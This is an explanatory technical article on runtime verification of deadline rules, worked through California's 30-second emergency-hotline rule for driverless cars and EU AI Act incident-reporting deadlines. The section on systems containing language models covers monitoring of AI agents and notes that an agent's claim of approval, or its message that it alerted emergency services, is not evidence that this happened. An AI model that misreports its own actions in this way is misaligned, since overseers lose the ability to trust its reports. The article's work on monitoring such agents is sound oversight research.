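# Runtime verification of bounded-time response in AI system logs

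## Logs, deadlines and runtime verification

Runtime verification checks what a system did against a precisely stated rule. A program called a *monitor* reads a record of the system's behaviour event by event and reports whether the system followed the rule. Many of these rules set a deadline, requiring that whenever one event happens, another follows within a fixed time. Such a rule is called a *bounded response property*.

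Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code has required companies whose cars drive on public roads with no human operator inside to run a dedicated telephone line for dispatchers, police officers and other emergency officials. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) included the same requirement in the permit regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company applying for a driverless testing permit must certify that the line is "equipped and staffed to ensure calls are picked up within 30 seconds".

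### The 30-second rule

The legislature passed the statute in 2024, after San Francisco's public safety officials had raised concerns about driverless cars. The worst case came before the rule took effect, on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals in the city and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers telephoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's briefing paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo told city supervisors that a surge in requests for remote assistance had delayed answers on its hotline, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

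Official descriptions of the rule differ slightly, in ways that matter for checking it. The statute, as reprinted by the legal publisher FindLaw, requires "a remote human operator" to answer the call and to have situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads. The regulation requires "remote operations support personnel" with awareness of the vehicle. The press release, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says more loosely that companies must respond to first responder calls within 30 seconds. A recorded greeting might count as a response under that wording, but it would not satisfy the statute or the regulation, since both require a person.

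Neither legal text specifies when the 30 seconds begin. (For a separate duty, which covers the two-way voice device in the car, the time limit starts when the official makes a request through the device.) Read strictly, the 30-second duty is also a duty to provide equipment and staff, so a single late answer might be evidence of a breach rather than a breach itself. The simpler reading, and the one a program can check, is that every call must be answered within 30 seconds.

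A company certifies its telephone line to the DMV. The new regulations also require regular reports on immobilised cars, hard braking, system failures and miles travelled, but the Assembly's paper lists no report on how quickly companies answer calls. A call log would allow a more direct check of response times.

### Three calls

Suppose that an operator's telephone system has stored the following entries. The example is invented.

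| Timestamp | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | call(c1) | The first call arrives |
| 09:00:10 | call(c2) | The second call arrives |
| 09:00:21 | answer(c1) | A member of staff picks up the first call |
| 09:00:52 | answer(c2) | A member of staff picks up the second call |
| 09:01:30 | call(c3) | The third call arrives |
| 09:01:50 | – | The log ends |

The company answered call c1 after 21 seconds, which is in time, and call c2 after 42 seconds, which is 12 seconds late. The log contains no answer to c3, but it ends 20 seconds after c3 arrived, ten seconds before the deadline of 09:02:00. The company may have answered in those ten seconds, so c3 is undecided. The rule covers every call, so the late answer to c2 breaks it whatever happened to c3.

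An *event* is one recorded happening with a name, data values and a *timestamp*, the time the recording machine attached to it. In the event at 09:00:10, the name is "call" and the data value is c2, which identifies the call. A *log* is the stored sequence of entries from which a monitor gets its events. In the 30-second rule, the *trigger* is the event that starts the clock, the arrival of a call. The *response* is the event that must follow, the answer. The *bound*, usually written *d*, is the longest time the rule allows between the two, here 30 seconds.

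The identifiers in the table show which answer belongs to which call. Without them, a careless check would count the same answer for both calls, 21 seconds after the first and 11 seconds after the second, and miss the late call.

### Checking one execution

A person can check three calls by eye, but a log with millions of entries has to be checked by machine. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) divides this work into stages. First, someone describes the wanted behaviour in terms of events, in a language exact enough for a machine. A monitor is then generated from that description, and engineers connect it to the system so that it receives the events it needs.

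What the monitor decides has a compact mathematical form. Write φ for the formula that expresses the rule, and L(φ) for the set of all executions that obey it. An execution is one run of the system, and *w* stands for the run that took place, as far as the monitor has seen it. Runtime verification asks whether

*w* ∈ L(φ),

that is, whether this one run is among the permitted ones. The monitor's answer is its *verdict*: satisfied, violated or, as with c3, unknown for the time being.

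Leucker and Schallhart, in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, compare the technique with two familiar ones, model checking and testing. Model checking asks for much more. An engineer first builds a formal model S of the system, and a program then examines every behaviour the model allows. In the notation of a lecture by Leucker (2023), the question becomes whether

L(S) ⊆ L(φ),

or whether all runs of the system satisfy the specification. If some run does not, the model checker returns it as a counterexample, as *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) explains. For the emergency line, S would have to describe how many people are on shift, how long they talk, and how calls queue. The counterexample might be three calls within ten seconds on a shift of two. That is a valuable thing to learn before any car is on the road. But a favourable result covers only what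 the engineer put into the model, and an engineer who left out citywide power cuts would have proved nothing about the night of 20 December.

Testing and runtime verification both examine real executions, but only a tester chooses the inputs. A tester of the emergency line would place trial calls, perhaps ten at once, and time the replies, while a monitor checks whatever calls come in. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) places runtime verification between testing and formal proof because it judges concrete executions by a formal standard but does not construct the inputs. A monitor can therefore detect late replies during the blackout even if nobody foresaw it. However, it cannot find a weakness until real calls expose it, and a day without late replies does not guarantee timely replies the next day.

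### Systems that contain a language model

The balance between these methods shifts when the system contains a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write replies and, in an *agent*, also choose actions such as sending a message or running a command. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) explains that these models are stochastic, so the same input can lead to different behaviour, that their developers keep updating them, and that their internal reasoning is opaque. Nobody can write down a faithful S for such a component, and Ferrando concludes that formal verification before deployment is impractical. A monitor does not need S, because it checks only the system's observable behaviour.

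This is an argument from a position paper, not a measurement, and the research literature only partly supports it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. The largest group, fifteen studies, checks before execution, while eight check during it, six check afterwards and nine have no definite time for checking. Five of the fifteen only translate ordinary language into formulas, and most of the fifteen need a finite workflow defined beforehand. Watching the run or reading the log is the usual choice only for agents that decide each step as they go, because they have no such plan to check in advance.

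*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, counts a monitor's verdict among the results that a second, independent tool could check. A regulator, or anyone else outside the company, who has the same log and formula can run a different monitor and compare the verdicts. A company's assurance that its staff answer promptly is harder to check in this way.

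### Online and offline monitoring

An *online* monitor reads events as they arrive, while the system is running. An *offline* monitor reads a stored log after the system has stopped. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) notes that an offline monitor can also read the log once enough events have accumulated.

The second call's 30 seconds ran out at 09:00:40. An online monitor with access to a clock could raise an alarm just after that, while the telephone was still ringing and a supervisor might be free to pick it up. An offline monitor that reads the log the next morning would find the same breach, but too late to help the caller.

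Online monitoring adds code to a running system and slows it somewhat, while offline monitoring adds only the writing of the log. *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (2024) points out that if events arrive faster than an online monitor can process them, they accumulate until memory overflows. Three calls in two minutes would not cause this, but a large fleet of software agents might. Offline monitors don't have to keep up with incoming events, but they can only handle finite logs.

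Some online monitors also prevent violations. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that can hold an agent's operation, consult its monitors, and block the operation before it has any effect. This works for forbidden actions, but a missed deadline is an omission, so there is nothing to block. For a bounded response property, an online monitor can at most warn people in time, for instance by checking a second, stricter bound of 20 seconds and alerting a supervisor when a call exceeds it.

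Offline checking suits auditors, who may receive only the log, and researchers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through several monitors and several versions of the rules. A live agent might have acted differently each time, which could have changed the results. Using the same recordings made it possible to compare the monitors and rules without that variation.

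### What a verdict rests on

Even if the monitor program is free of errors, its verdict depends on the formula, the event mapping and the log.

The formula has to express the rule that people meant, because a monitor checks whatever formula it is given, even a mistaken one. Translating English into logic is easy to get wrong, and software that does it automatically often makes mistakes. Dantas and colleagues cite one tool that uses a language model to translate requirements into a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The tool was right in 44.4% of cases alone and in 86.11% when a person helped to resolve ambiguities.

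The *event mapping* is the step that turns raw log entries into the named events that the formula refers to. A telephone system has no entry called answer(c1). It may have one entry for a line opening, another for a recorded greeting and a third for a connection to a staff member's headset, and somebody must decide which of them counts. Ferrando (2026) gives an exact condition for a mapping that keeps enough information. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor sees of an execution τ, and b(τ) the correct answer about that execution. The mapping is sufficient if, for any two executions τ and τ′ that can occur,

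obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

Executions that look the same to the monitor must have the same correct verdict. Suppose the mapping treats every opening of the line as an answer. A call that a person picks up after 21 seconds then looks the same as a call that a machine picks up after 21 seconds and puts on hold for 53 minutes. Only the first call satisfies the rule, but no monitor that uses this mapping can tell them apart, whatever its formula.

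The same care applies to agents. Ferrando observes that a model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence of the approval. Similarly, an agent's message that it has alerted the emergency services is not the same event as the alert. Some parts of a rule may also leave no log entry to map. Call logs record when a person picked up, and probably who it was, but they hardly show whether that person had situational awareness of the car.

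Finally, errors in the log can make a verdict wrong. In the example, the verdict on c2 depends on a single entry, the answer at 09:00:52. If the clock on the machine that wrote this entry was 17 seconds ahead of the clock on the machine that recorded the call, the member of staff actually answered at 09:00:35, after 25 seconds, and c2 was in time.

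## What a bounded response property says

Before a monitor can check the 30-second rule, somebody has to write it as a formula. The usual language for deadlines is *metric temporal logic* (MTL), a logic for statements about the order of events and the time between them. Koymans introduced it in 1990, as Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell recount in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2019). The 30-second rule takes one short line in MTL, but the obvious formula is wrong because it passes c2, the late call.

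### Timed words and operators

MTL treats a log as a *timed word*, a sequence of pairs (a₁, t₁)(a₂, t₂)… in which each pair is an event with its timestamp and the timestamps never decrease. Plain MTL has no place for data values, so the identifiers c1, c2 and c3 drop out. Counted in seconds from 09:00:00, the example log becomes

(call, 0) (call, 10) (answer, 21) (answer, 52) (call, 90).

Each place in the sequence is a *time point*, where the system recorded something and a monitor can evaluate a formula. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, let neighbouring time points share a timestamp, whereas Ho and colleagues require timestamps to increase strictly. The looser definition fits real logs better, because a telephone system that records whole seconds will eventually log two events in the same second. Both definitions allow infinite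 timed words, and Amara and colleagues interpret their formulas only over these. Under that interpretation, a log is the beginning of a longer word, which is why c3 is undecided.

Formulas combine event names using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and operators that refer to later or earlier times. The definitions below follow *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti, 2015), which is about checking business processes against their logs. The letters φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and [a,b] is a range of permitted time differences.

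| Formula | Name | True at time point i if |
|---|---|---|
| φ U[a,b] ψ | until | ψ is true at some time point j, at i or later, with tⱼ − tᵢ in [a,b], and φ is true at every time point from i up to the one before j |
| φ S[a,b] ψ | since | ψ is true at some time point j, at i or earlier, with tᵢ − tⱼ in [a,b], and φ is true at every time point after j, up to and including i |
| ◇[a,b] ψ | eventually | ψ is true at i or later, at a time difference in [a,b] |
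| □[a,b] ψ | always | ψ is true at every such time point |
| ◆[a,b] ψ | once | ψ is true at i or earlier, at a time difference in [a,b] |

The only basic temporal operators are until and since. "Eventually ψ" abbreviates "true until ψ", "once ψ" abbreviates "true since ψ", and "always ψ" means that ¬ψ never holds. An operator without an interval covers the whole future or the whole past. For instance, ¬logoff S logon is true whenever a member of staff has logged on and not logged off since.

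Under these definitions, a monitor evaluates formulas only at time points, not between them. *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can change whether a formula holds. In its example, a run starts at time 0 and the next event, c, comes at 3.2. The formula requires a moment after the start, and within 2 time units of it, from which c still lies ahead. Many such moments exist if the run is observed continuously, but the log contains none because the system recorded nothing between 0 and 3.2. Bounded response is less sensitive to this difference because the trigger and the response both leave log entries.

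### The formula, and the call it misses

In MTL the 30-second rule looks like this:

□(call → ◇[0,30s] answer)

The box □ means "at every time point", and "call →" means "if a call arrives at that point, then". The diamond ◇ means "at that point or a later one", the interval [0,30s] limits the wait to 30 seconds, and "answer" is the event that must occur within that time. Bouyer and colleagues give a formula of the same form for the requirement that a repair follows every problem within five minutes. They note that ordinary temporal logic cannot express this requirement because it describes only the order of events.

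A monitor evaluates the part inside the brackets at each time point of the example log:

| Time point | Second | Event | Answer in the next 30 seconds? | call → ◇[0,30s] answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | call | yes, at 21 | true |
| 2 | 10 | call | yes, at 21 | true |
| 3 | 21 | answer | does not matter | true |
| 4 | 52 | answer | does not matter | true |
| 5 | 90 | call | none by 110, when the log ends | undecided |

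No call arrives at time points 3 and 4, so the "if" part is false and the implication is true. The mistake is at time point 2, where the answer to c1 also counts as an answer to c2 because the formula has no identifiers to tell the two calls apart.

This is the *matching problem*, and on a busy night it can hide almost every unanswered call. If an employee picked up one call every 30 seconds, the formula would stay true no matter how many other callers were left on hold.

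### Matching each answer to its call

*Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) extends MTL with variables, so that a response can refer to its own trigger:

□∀c.(call(c) → ◇[0,30s] answer(c))

The new part, ∀c, means "for every value c". The whole formula means that at every time point, for every identifier c, if call c arrives, an answer to that same call follows within 30 seconds.

*Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) explains that MFOTL attaches a structure to each time point, in effect a set of tables showing which data values stand in which relation at that moment. At 09:00:10 the "call" table contains c2 and the "answer" table is empty. To evaluate the formula there, a monitor considers each possible value of c. For c1 and c3 the "if" part is false, since neither call arrives at that moment. For c2 it is true, so the log must contain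 answer(c2) between 09:00:10 and 09:00:40. The only answer(c2) entry is at 09:00:52, so the formula is false.

Merely mentioning identifiers is not enough. In the formula

□((∃c.call(c)) → ◇[0,30s] (∃c.answer(c))),

where ∃c reads "for some value c", the two halves have separate quantifiers. It requires only some answer after some call, just like the MTL version, and c2 passes again.

A monitor for MFOTL can also report which call was late. Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel explain in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* that such tools accept formulas with free variables, which no quantifier binds, and output the values that make the formula true. Given a formula for "call c was late", with c free, the monitor would output c2.

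Burattin and colleagues use a more general pattern that adds two conditions. An *activation condition* limits which triggers count, for example only calls from emergency officials. A *correlation condition* relates the data of the response to the data of the trigger. For the telephone line, it requires the two identifiers to be equal. In a system without a shared identifier, it might require that the answer came on the same line or concerned the same car, and the verdict would be only as reliable as the guess that the call and answer belong together.

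The extra expressive power makes automated reasoning harder. Burattin and colleagues note that many reasoning tasks are undecidable for MFOTL, which means that no program can solve them in every case. According to Amara and colleagues, even in MTL no program can decide for every formula whether any execution satisfies it. Engineers therefore have no general method for proving that a list of timing rules is free of contradictions. Checking one log against one rule is much easier.

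### The freeze quantifier

Some logics use a more modest device. Alur and Henzinger, in *A Really Temporal Logic*, introduced the *freeze quantifier*, which stores the current time in a variable. They write bounded response as

□x.(p → ◇y.(q ∧ y ≤ x + 10)).

Here x holds the time of the request p and y the time of the response q, which may be at most 10 units later. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, freeze data values as well. At each time point a *register* holds one value from the current event, and the symbol ↓ copies that value into a variable. Their example is a bank rule: after a transaction of $2,000 or more, the same customer may make no other transaction for three days. The customer's identifier goes into a register, and the formula compares later transactions with it. With a register called *id*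 for the call identifier, the emergency-line rule becomes

□↓ⁱᵈc.(call(c) → ◇[0,30s] answer(c)).

On the example log this catches c2, just as the MFOTL formula does. But a register holds only one value, and Basin and colleagues assume in their example that at most one transaction happens at each time point. Their timestamps also increase strictly, so two calls logged in the same second would have to share a time point. The register would hold only one of the two identifiers and the other call would go unchecked, whereas the quantifier ∀c covers both calls.

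### Hard cases

An answer after exactly 30 seconds is in time under the formula above, because the square brackets in [0,30s] include both ends. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) defines intervals this way. Burattin and colleagues instead use half-open intervals [a,b), which exclude b, so [0,30) would reject the same answer. If timestamps are whole seconds, an engineer can write [0,31) to accept it. But if the system later switches to milliseconds, the same formula will also accept an answer after 30.9 seconds.

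Rounding makes the limit less exact. When a system truncates timestamps to whole seconds, a recorded difference of 30 seconds can represent any real delay between just over 29 seconds and just under 31. Alur and Henzinger accept whole-number clocks as a compromise because reasoning about exact times may be prohibitively difficult. The practical remedy for borderline cases is to use a finer clock.

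**Duplicate triggers** each start their own 30 seconds, so a repeated entry never extends the earlier deadline. Suppose the telephone system had written call(c2) twice, at 09:00:10 and 09:00:12. An answer at 09:00:41 would break the rule because it would be late for the first entry, though in time for the second. One answer can satisfy both entries. In Burattin and colleagues' checking procedure, a response satisfies every waiting trigger that it matches.

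Their stricter pattern, *alternate response*, forbids a second trigger before the response. The formula they give for it moves to the next time point and applies "until" with its interval from there. The time limit then runs from the event after the trigger, although their explanation counts it from the trigger itself. For c2 the 30 seconds would begin at 09:00:21 and end at 09:00:51. The *strict* until that Amara and colleagues use avoids the problem, because it measures from the trigger but leaves the trigger's own time point out of the condition. Read in that way,

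□∀c.(call(c) → (¬call(c) U[0,30s] answer(c)))

expresses what the pattern intends. Mistakes of this kind are easy to make even for specialists. Amara and colleagues had to withdraw a rule from their own earlier paper for rewriting a negated "until", which is correct in untimed logic and fails once the operator has an interval.

**One response may be meant to close several incidents.** An operator whose cars have stopped all over a city might fix a common fault and write a single entry, resolve(b7), for a batch of forty incidents. A formula that looks for resolve(i) for each incident i will report forty breaches. Either the event mapping has to turn the one entry into forty events, which MFOTL can place at the same time point, or the log has to record which incidents the batch covers:

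□∀i.(incident(i) → ◇[0,d] ∃b.(resolve(b) ∧ covers(b,i))).

Here d is the bound. Whether one response should count for many triggers depends on the rule, and we cannot decide it by logic. It seems reasonable for stalled cars but not for the emergency line, where picking up one call leaves the other callers waiting.

**An automatic acknowledgement** needs its own event name, separate from the real response. A company may then have two deadlines, say a recorded greeting within 5 seconds and a person within 30, and two formulas can express them independently. Putting both into one formula is riskier. Consider

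□∀c.(call(c) → ◇[0,30s] (greeting(c) ∧ ◇[0,30s] answer(c))).

The inner 30-second limit starts at the greeting, so the formula would still be true if a person picked up a full minute after the call arrived. Alur and Henzinger point out that operators with intervals always relate neighbouring events, whereas a frozen variable makes it possible to measure from the first event. If x stores the time the call arrived and y is the time a person answers, the condition is y ≤ x + 30.

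**A response logged before its trigger** does not count, since ◇ looks only forwards. If answer(c4) has the timestamp 09:05:20 and call(c4) has 09:05:21, the formula treats c4 as unanswered. Burattin and colleagues have a pattern called *responded existence* that accepts the response on either side of the trigger. A cautious version allows a couple of seconds:

□∀c.(call(c) → (◆[0,2s] answer(c) ∨ ◇[0,30s] answer(c))).

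A call can't be answered before it rings, so a log entry showing that order points to a fault in the log. The tolerance corrects for this fault but may hide others. With incidents, the response may really have come first. A remote operator might stop a car and then file the incident report, which should not count as a failure under a rule about reacting quickly.

### Rules that look similar

Leaving out the interval gives the *unbounded response* property, □∀c.(call(c) → ◇ answer(c)). It holds for c2 and would also hold for a caller who waited 53 minutes for an answer. No finite log can show that a company has broken it, since an answer may always come later. According to *Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications* (2010), bounded response is equivalent to unbounded response together with the condition that a clock timing the request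 never exceeds the bound.

*Precedence* rules run the other way, from an event back to something that had to come first. Basin, in *Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic*, gives the example of an institute whose employees may publish a report only after an approval at most ten days old:

□∀r.(publish(r) → ◆[0,10 days] approve(r)).

Publication is the trigger here, and the required event must come before it. A rule of this type in *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies on groups of cooperating AI agents, allows an agent to send outreach messages only if a database query took place in the preceding 3,600 seconds. Such rules suit dangerous actions because a monitor can check at the moment of the action whether the condition is met. Burattin and colleagues check precedence with the same procedure as response, but read the log backwards.

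It is tempting to turn the emergency-line rule round as well:

□∀c.(answer(c) → ◆[0,30s] call(c)).

On the example log, this formula gives the right result for c2, which was answered after 42 seconds. But if staff had never answered c2, the log would contain no answer(c2), so nothing would trigger the check and the formula would be true, as it would be for a company that answered no calls.

Service contracts often set *percentile targets*, such as 99% of calls answered in time, whereas a single late call violates a bounded response property. Checking a percentile target means comparing the number of calls answered in time with the total number of calls, which requires operators that MTL and standard MFOTL lack. In *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu use an extension of MFOTL with *aggregation* operators, which compute sums and counts over a period. Their example requires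 each customer's withdrawals over 30 days to total less than 10,000. The formula includes the time point number with each withdrawal because MFOTL works with sets, in which two withdrawals of the same amount would otherwise merge into one.

A count also depends on which triggers it includes. Burattin and colleagues define a *fulfilment ratio*, the percentage of triggers that got their response, and count every trigger still waiting at the end of a log as a violation. In the example, this gives one call in three. Leaving out c3, whose time had not run out, gives one in two. The period counted matters even more. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emergency calls in a month and answers all of them promptly except 31 on the night of a power cut. It has answered 99.69% in time and met a 99% target, but it may have answered no calls within the limit on the night when the line mattered most.

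None of these properties measures how late an answer was. *Quantitative semantics* replaces true and false with a number, often called *robustness*. Its sign shows whether the rule was kept, and its size shows by how much it was kept or broken. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the comparison u < v the value v − u, reverses the sign for "not", and takes the larger value for "or". "For every" then takes the lowest value of all cases. The comparison "delay < 30" scores 30 − 21 = 9 for call c1 and 30 − 42 = −12 for c2, so the rule scores −12 over the two calls. An answer after exactly 30 seconds scores 0, so the sign doesn't show whether it was in time.

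A company can use this kind of score to see that its answers are drifting towards the limit while all of them are still in time. But the score is the lowest value for any call, so it reflects only the worst one. A thousand calls each one second late score −1, while a single call 12 seconds late scores −12, which is much worse. Chalupa and colleagues also warn against combining quantities with different units. If one rule covered both the seconds until an answer and the metres a car had moved, its score would have no direct physical meaning unless engineers converted both to a common scale.

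## Turning legal deadlines into checkable properties

Turning a legal deadline into a bounded response property requires identifying its trigger, response, bound and exceptions. A monitor can check the property only if the log records both the trigger and the response. The 30-second rule in section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code meets this condition fairly well, since a telephone system can record when calls arrive and when staff answer them. Laws on reporting AI incidents meet it poorly, because most of their deadlines run from when a company learns something, and few systems log that.

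### Two minutes and 30 business days

Section 38751 contains a deadline for clearing emergency scenes. An emergency official may send an *emergency geofencing message*, which identifies a place and directs driverless cars to leave or avoid it. In the text that FindLaw reprints, the manufacturer must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes of receiving the message. With geofence(m) for the receipt of message m and direct(m) for the direction to the fleet, the rule is

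□∀m.(geofence(m) → ◇[0,120s] direct(m)).

The response here is the manufacturer's instruction, not the departure of the cars. If the instruction went out after 40 seconds and a car stayed beside the fire for an hour, the formula would still be true. It also treats the fleet as a single recipient. Where the operator's system sends a separate command to each car, one entry direct(m) could conceal fifty cars that got no command. A stricter version covers each car v that is on the road when the message arrives:

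□∀m.∀v.((geofence(m) ∧ active(v)) → ◇[0,120s] direct(v,m)).

A monitor can compute active(v) from the log of departures and returns, using the "since" operator. Lawyers would have to decide whether the statute requires a command to every car, including those on the far side of the state.

Officials may send the message by any commonly available method. An email or a data link leaves a timestamped entry, but a dispatcher who reads out a street address by telephone leaves only the record of a call. Somebody would have to listen to the recording to find out that the call contained a geofencing message and at what second the dispatcher gave it.

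Section 38751 exempts commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from several duties, such as carrying the two-way voice device, but not from the two-minute rule. An event mapping that excluded all of these vehicles would therefore miss breaches of that rule.

Before an official can send such messages, the manufacturer has to explain how. It must supply "all information necessary" within 30 business days of receiving the official's notice. Both letters have dates, so a correspondence log could contain the trigger and the response, though a person would have to judge whether the information was complete.

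The interval [0,30d] cannot express this bound, because the length of 30 business days depends on the starting date. Suppose that a notice arrived on Monday 2 November 2026. If only weekends are left out, the deadline is 14 December. Leaving out Veterans Day, Thanksgiving and the day after it, a state holiday in California, moves it to 17 December. Section 38751 has no definition of a business day, so somebody has to choose the calendar. The event mapping can then calculate the last day and insert an artificial event, due(n), at the end of it. The formula

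□∀n.(due(n) → ◆ supply(n))

is true if the manufacturer supplied the information at any time before that. It looks backwards, like the reversed emergency-line formula that let a company escape by never answering. But this one catches a manufacturer that never replies, because the mapping inserts due(n) whatever the manufacturer does.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications or score people's credit. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, *Article 73*, the provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must report every serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the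 environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The provider has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if a person has died. It has two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a *widespread infringement*, which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states.

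These deadlines are outer limits. The main duty is to report immediately once the provider has established that its system caused or probably caused the harm. A provider that finds the cause on the first day and reports on the fourteenth satisfies a formula with a 15-day bound but may still have broken the law.

The bound can also change after the clock has started. If an injured person dies 12 days after the provider learned of the injury, a 10-day limit counted from when the provider learned of it has already passed. The sensible reading is that the death starts a separate clock, but a monitor could apply that reading only if the log recorded the death as a separate event.

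Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. A mapping that accepts only complete reports as the response would therefore raise false alarms. The complete report has no time limit, so the duty to send it is an unbounded response property.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes several exceptions. For medical devices, and for many banks and infrastructure operators that already report incidents under other EU laws, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The two-day limit for infrastructure will therefore rarely apply, since the AI systems most likely to disrupt a power grid fall under the exception. Article 73 does not cover motor vehicles at all, so an incident involving a driverless taxi would not trigger a reporting deadline. These exceptions add little difficulty to monitoring because they depend on what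 the system is, which a lawyer can determine once, before monitoring begins.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the limits of 15, 10 and two days but changes who receives some reports. Where one company developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the report now goes, with some exceptions, to the European Commission's AI Office. A formula that requires a report to a national regulator would wrongly record a violation in these cases.

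The start date of the duty is harder to determine. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 takes effect, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), its notice announcing the draft guidance, gave the same month. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amended Act applies to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, from 2 December 2027, and to those that are part of a regulated product from 2 August 2028. A provider could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those dates, so no Article 73 deadline can start running, though a cautious provider would report anyway.

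### What the Act requires companies to log

The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires logging. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

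All of this is part of the rules for high-risk systems and is postponed with them. The amendments also allow the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in certain regulated products where product law gives equal protection. Those articles include the provider's logging duties but not the deployer's.

Such logs would help an investigator reconstruct what the system did, but they would not be enough to check compliance with Article 73. They record the system's behaviour, while the trigger and response in Article 73 happen in the company's offices. The evidence for those is more likely to be in support tickets, emails and the regulator's inbox. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short. If a rejected applicant's complaint reaches the provider in the seventh month, the 15 days start then, and the log of the rejection may already be gone.

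After an incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The European Commission's draft counts changes to log files among these alterations. This is a precedence rule, and a monitor could check it if the storage system recorded every change to the log files.

### A deadline that passes to someone else

The draft guidance also contains a chain of deadlines. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. The deployer must also alert the authorities, but the provider remains responsible for the full report and the investigation. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its obligations pass to the deployer.

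Let identify(i) stand for the deployer's identification of incident i, inform(i) for its message to the provider, reply(i) for the provider's answer and report(i) for the deployer's own full report. Two formulas cover the ordinary case:

□∀i.(identify(i) → ◇[0,24h] inform(i))

□∀i.((identify(i) ∧ ◇[0,24h] (inform(i) ∧ ¬◇[0,24h] reply(i))) → ◇[0,15d] report(i))

The second formula requires a report if the deployer informed the provider in time and got no reply in the following 24 hours. Its 15 days run from identify(i), because Article 73 counts from when the deployer itself became aware. Starting from inform(i) would give the deployer up to an extra day. Both formulas are necessary because a deployer that never informed the provider would satisfy the second but violate the first.

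The chain barely fits within the two-day limit. Suppose an employer discovers at 09:00 on a Monday that its recruitment system has rejected candidates in several countries because of their ethnicity. It informs the provider at 09:00 on Tuesday, as late as the draft allows, and has had no answer by 09:00 on Wednesday. If two days means 48 hours, the report is due at the moment the employer becomes responsible for it. The EU's general rules on time limits, in Regulation 1182/71, exclude the day of the event and let a period in days run to the end of its last day. Under those rules the employer has until the end of Wednesday, so checking the two-day limit requires calendar dates as well as elapsed time.

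Some deadlines start from a company's own previous response. According to the draft, NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours of awareness, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within one month of submitting the notification. A company that notifies after 10 hours must therefore deliver its final report about two and a half days sooner than one that uses all 72. One incident may also start deadlines under several such laws. The Commission's draft reporting form has a field for parallel reports, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. This field could help a monitor match the reports.

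### Deadlines for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A monitor cannot check this requirement as written, because the phrase gives no number for the time interval.

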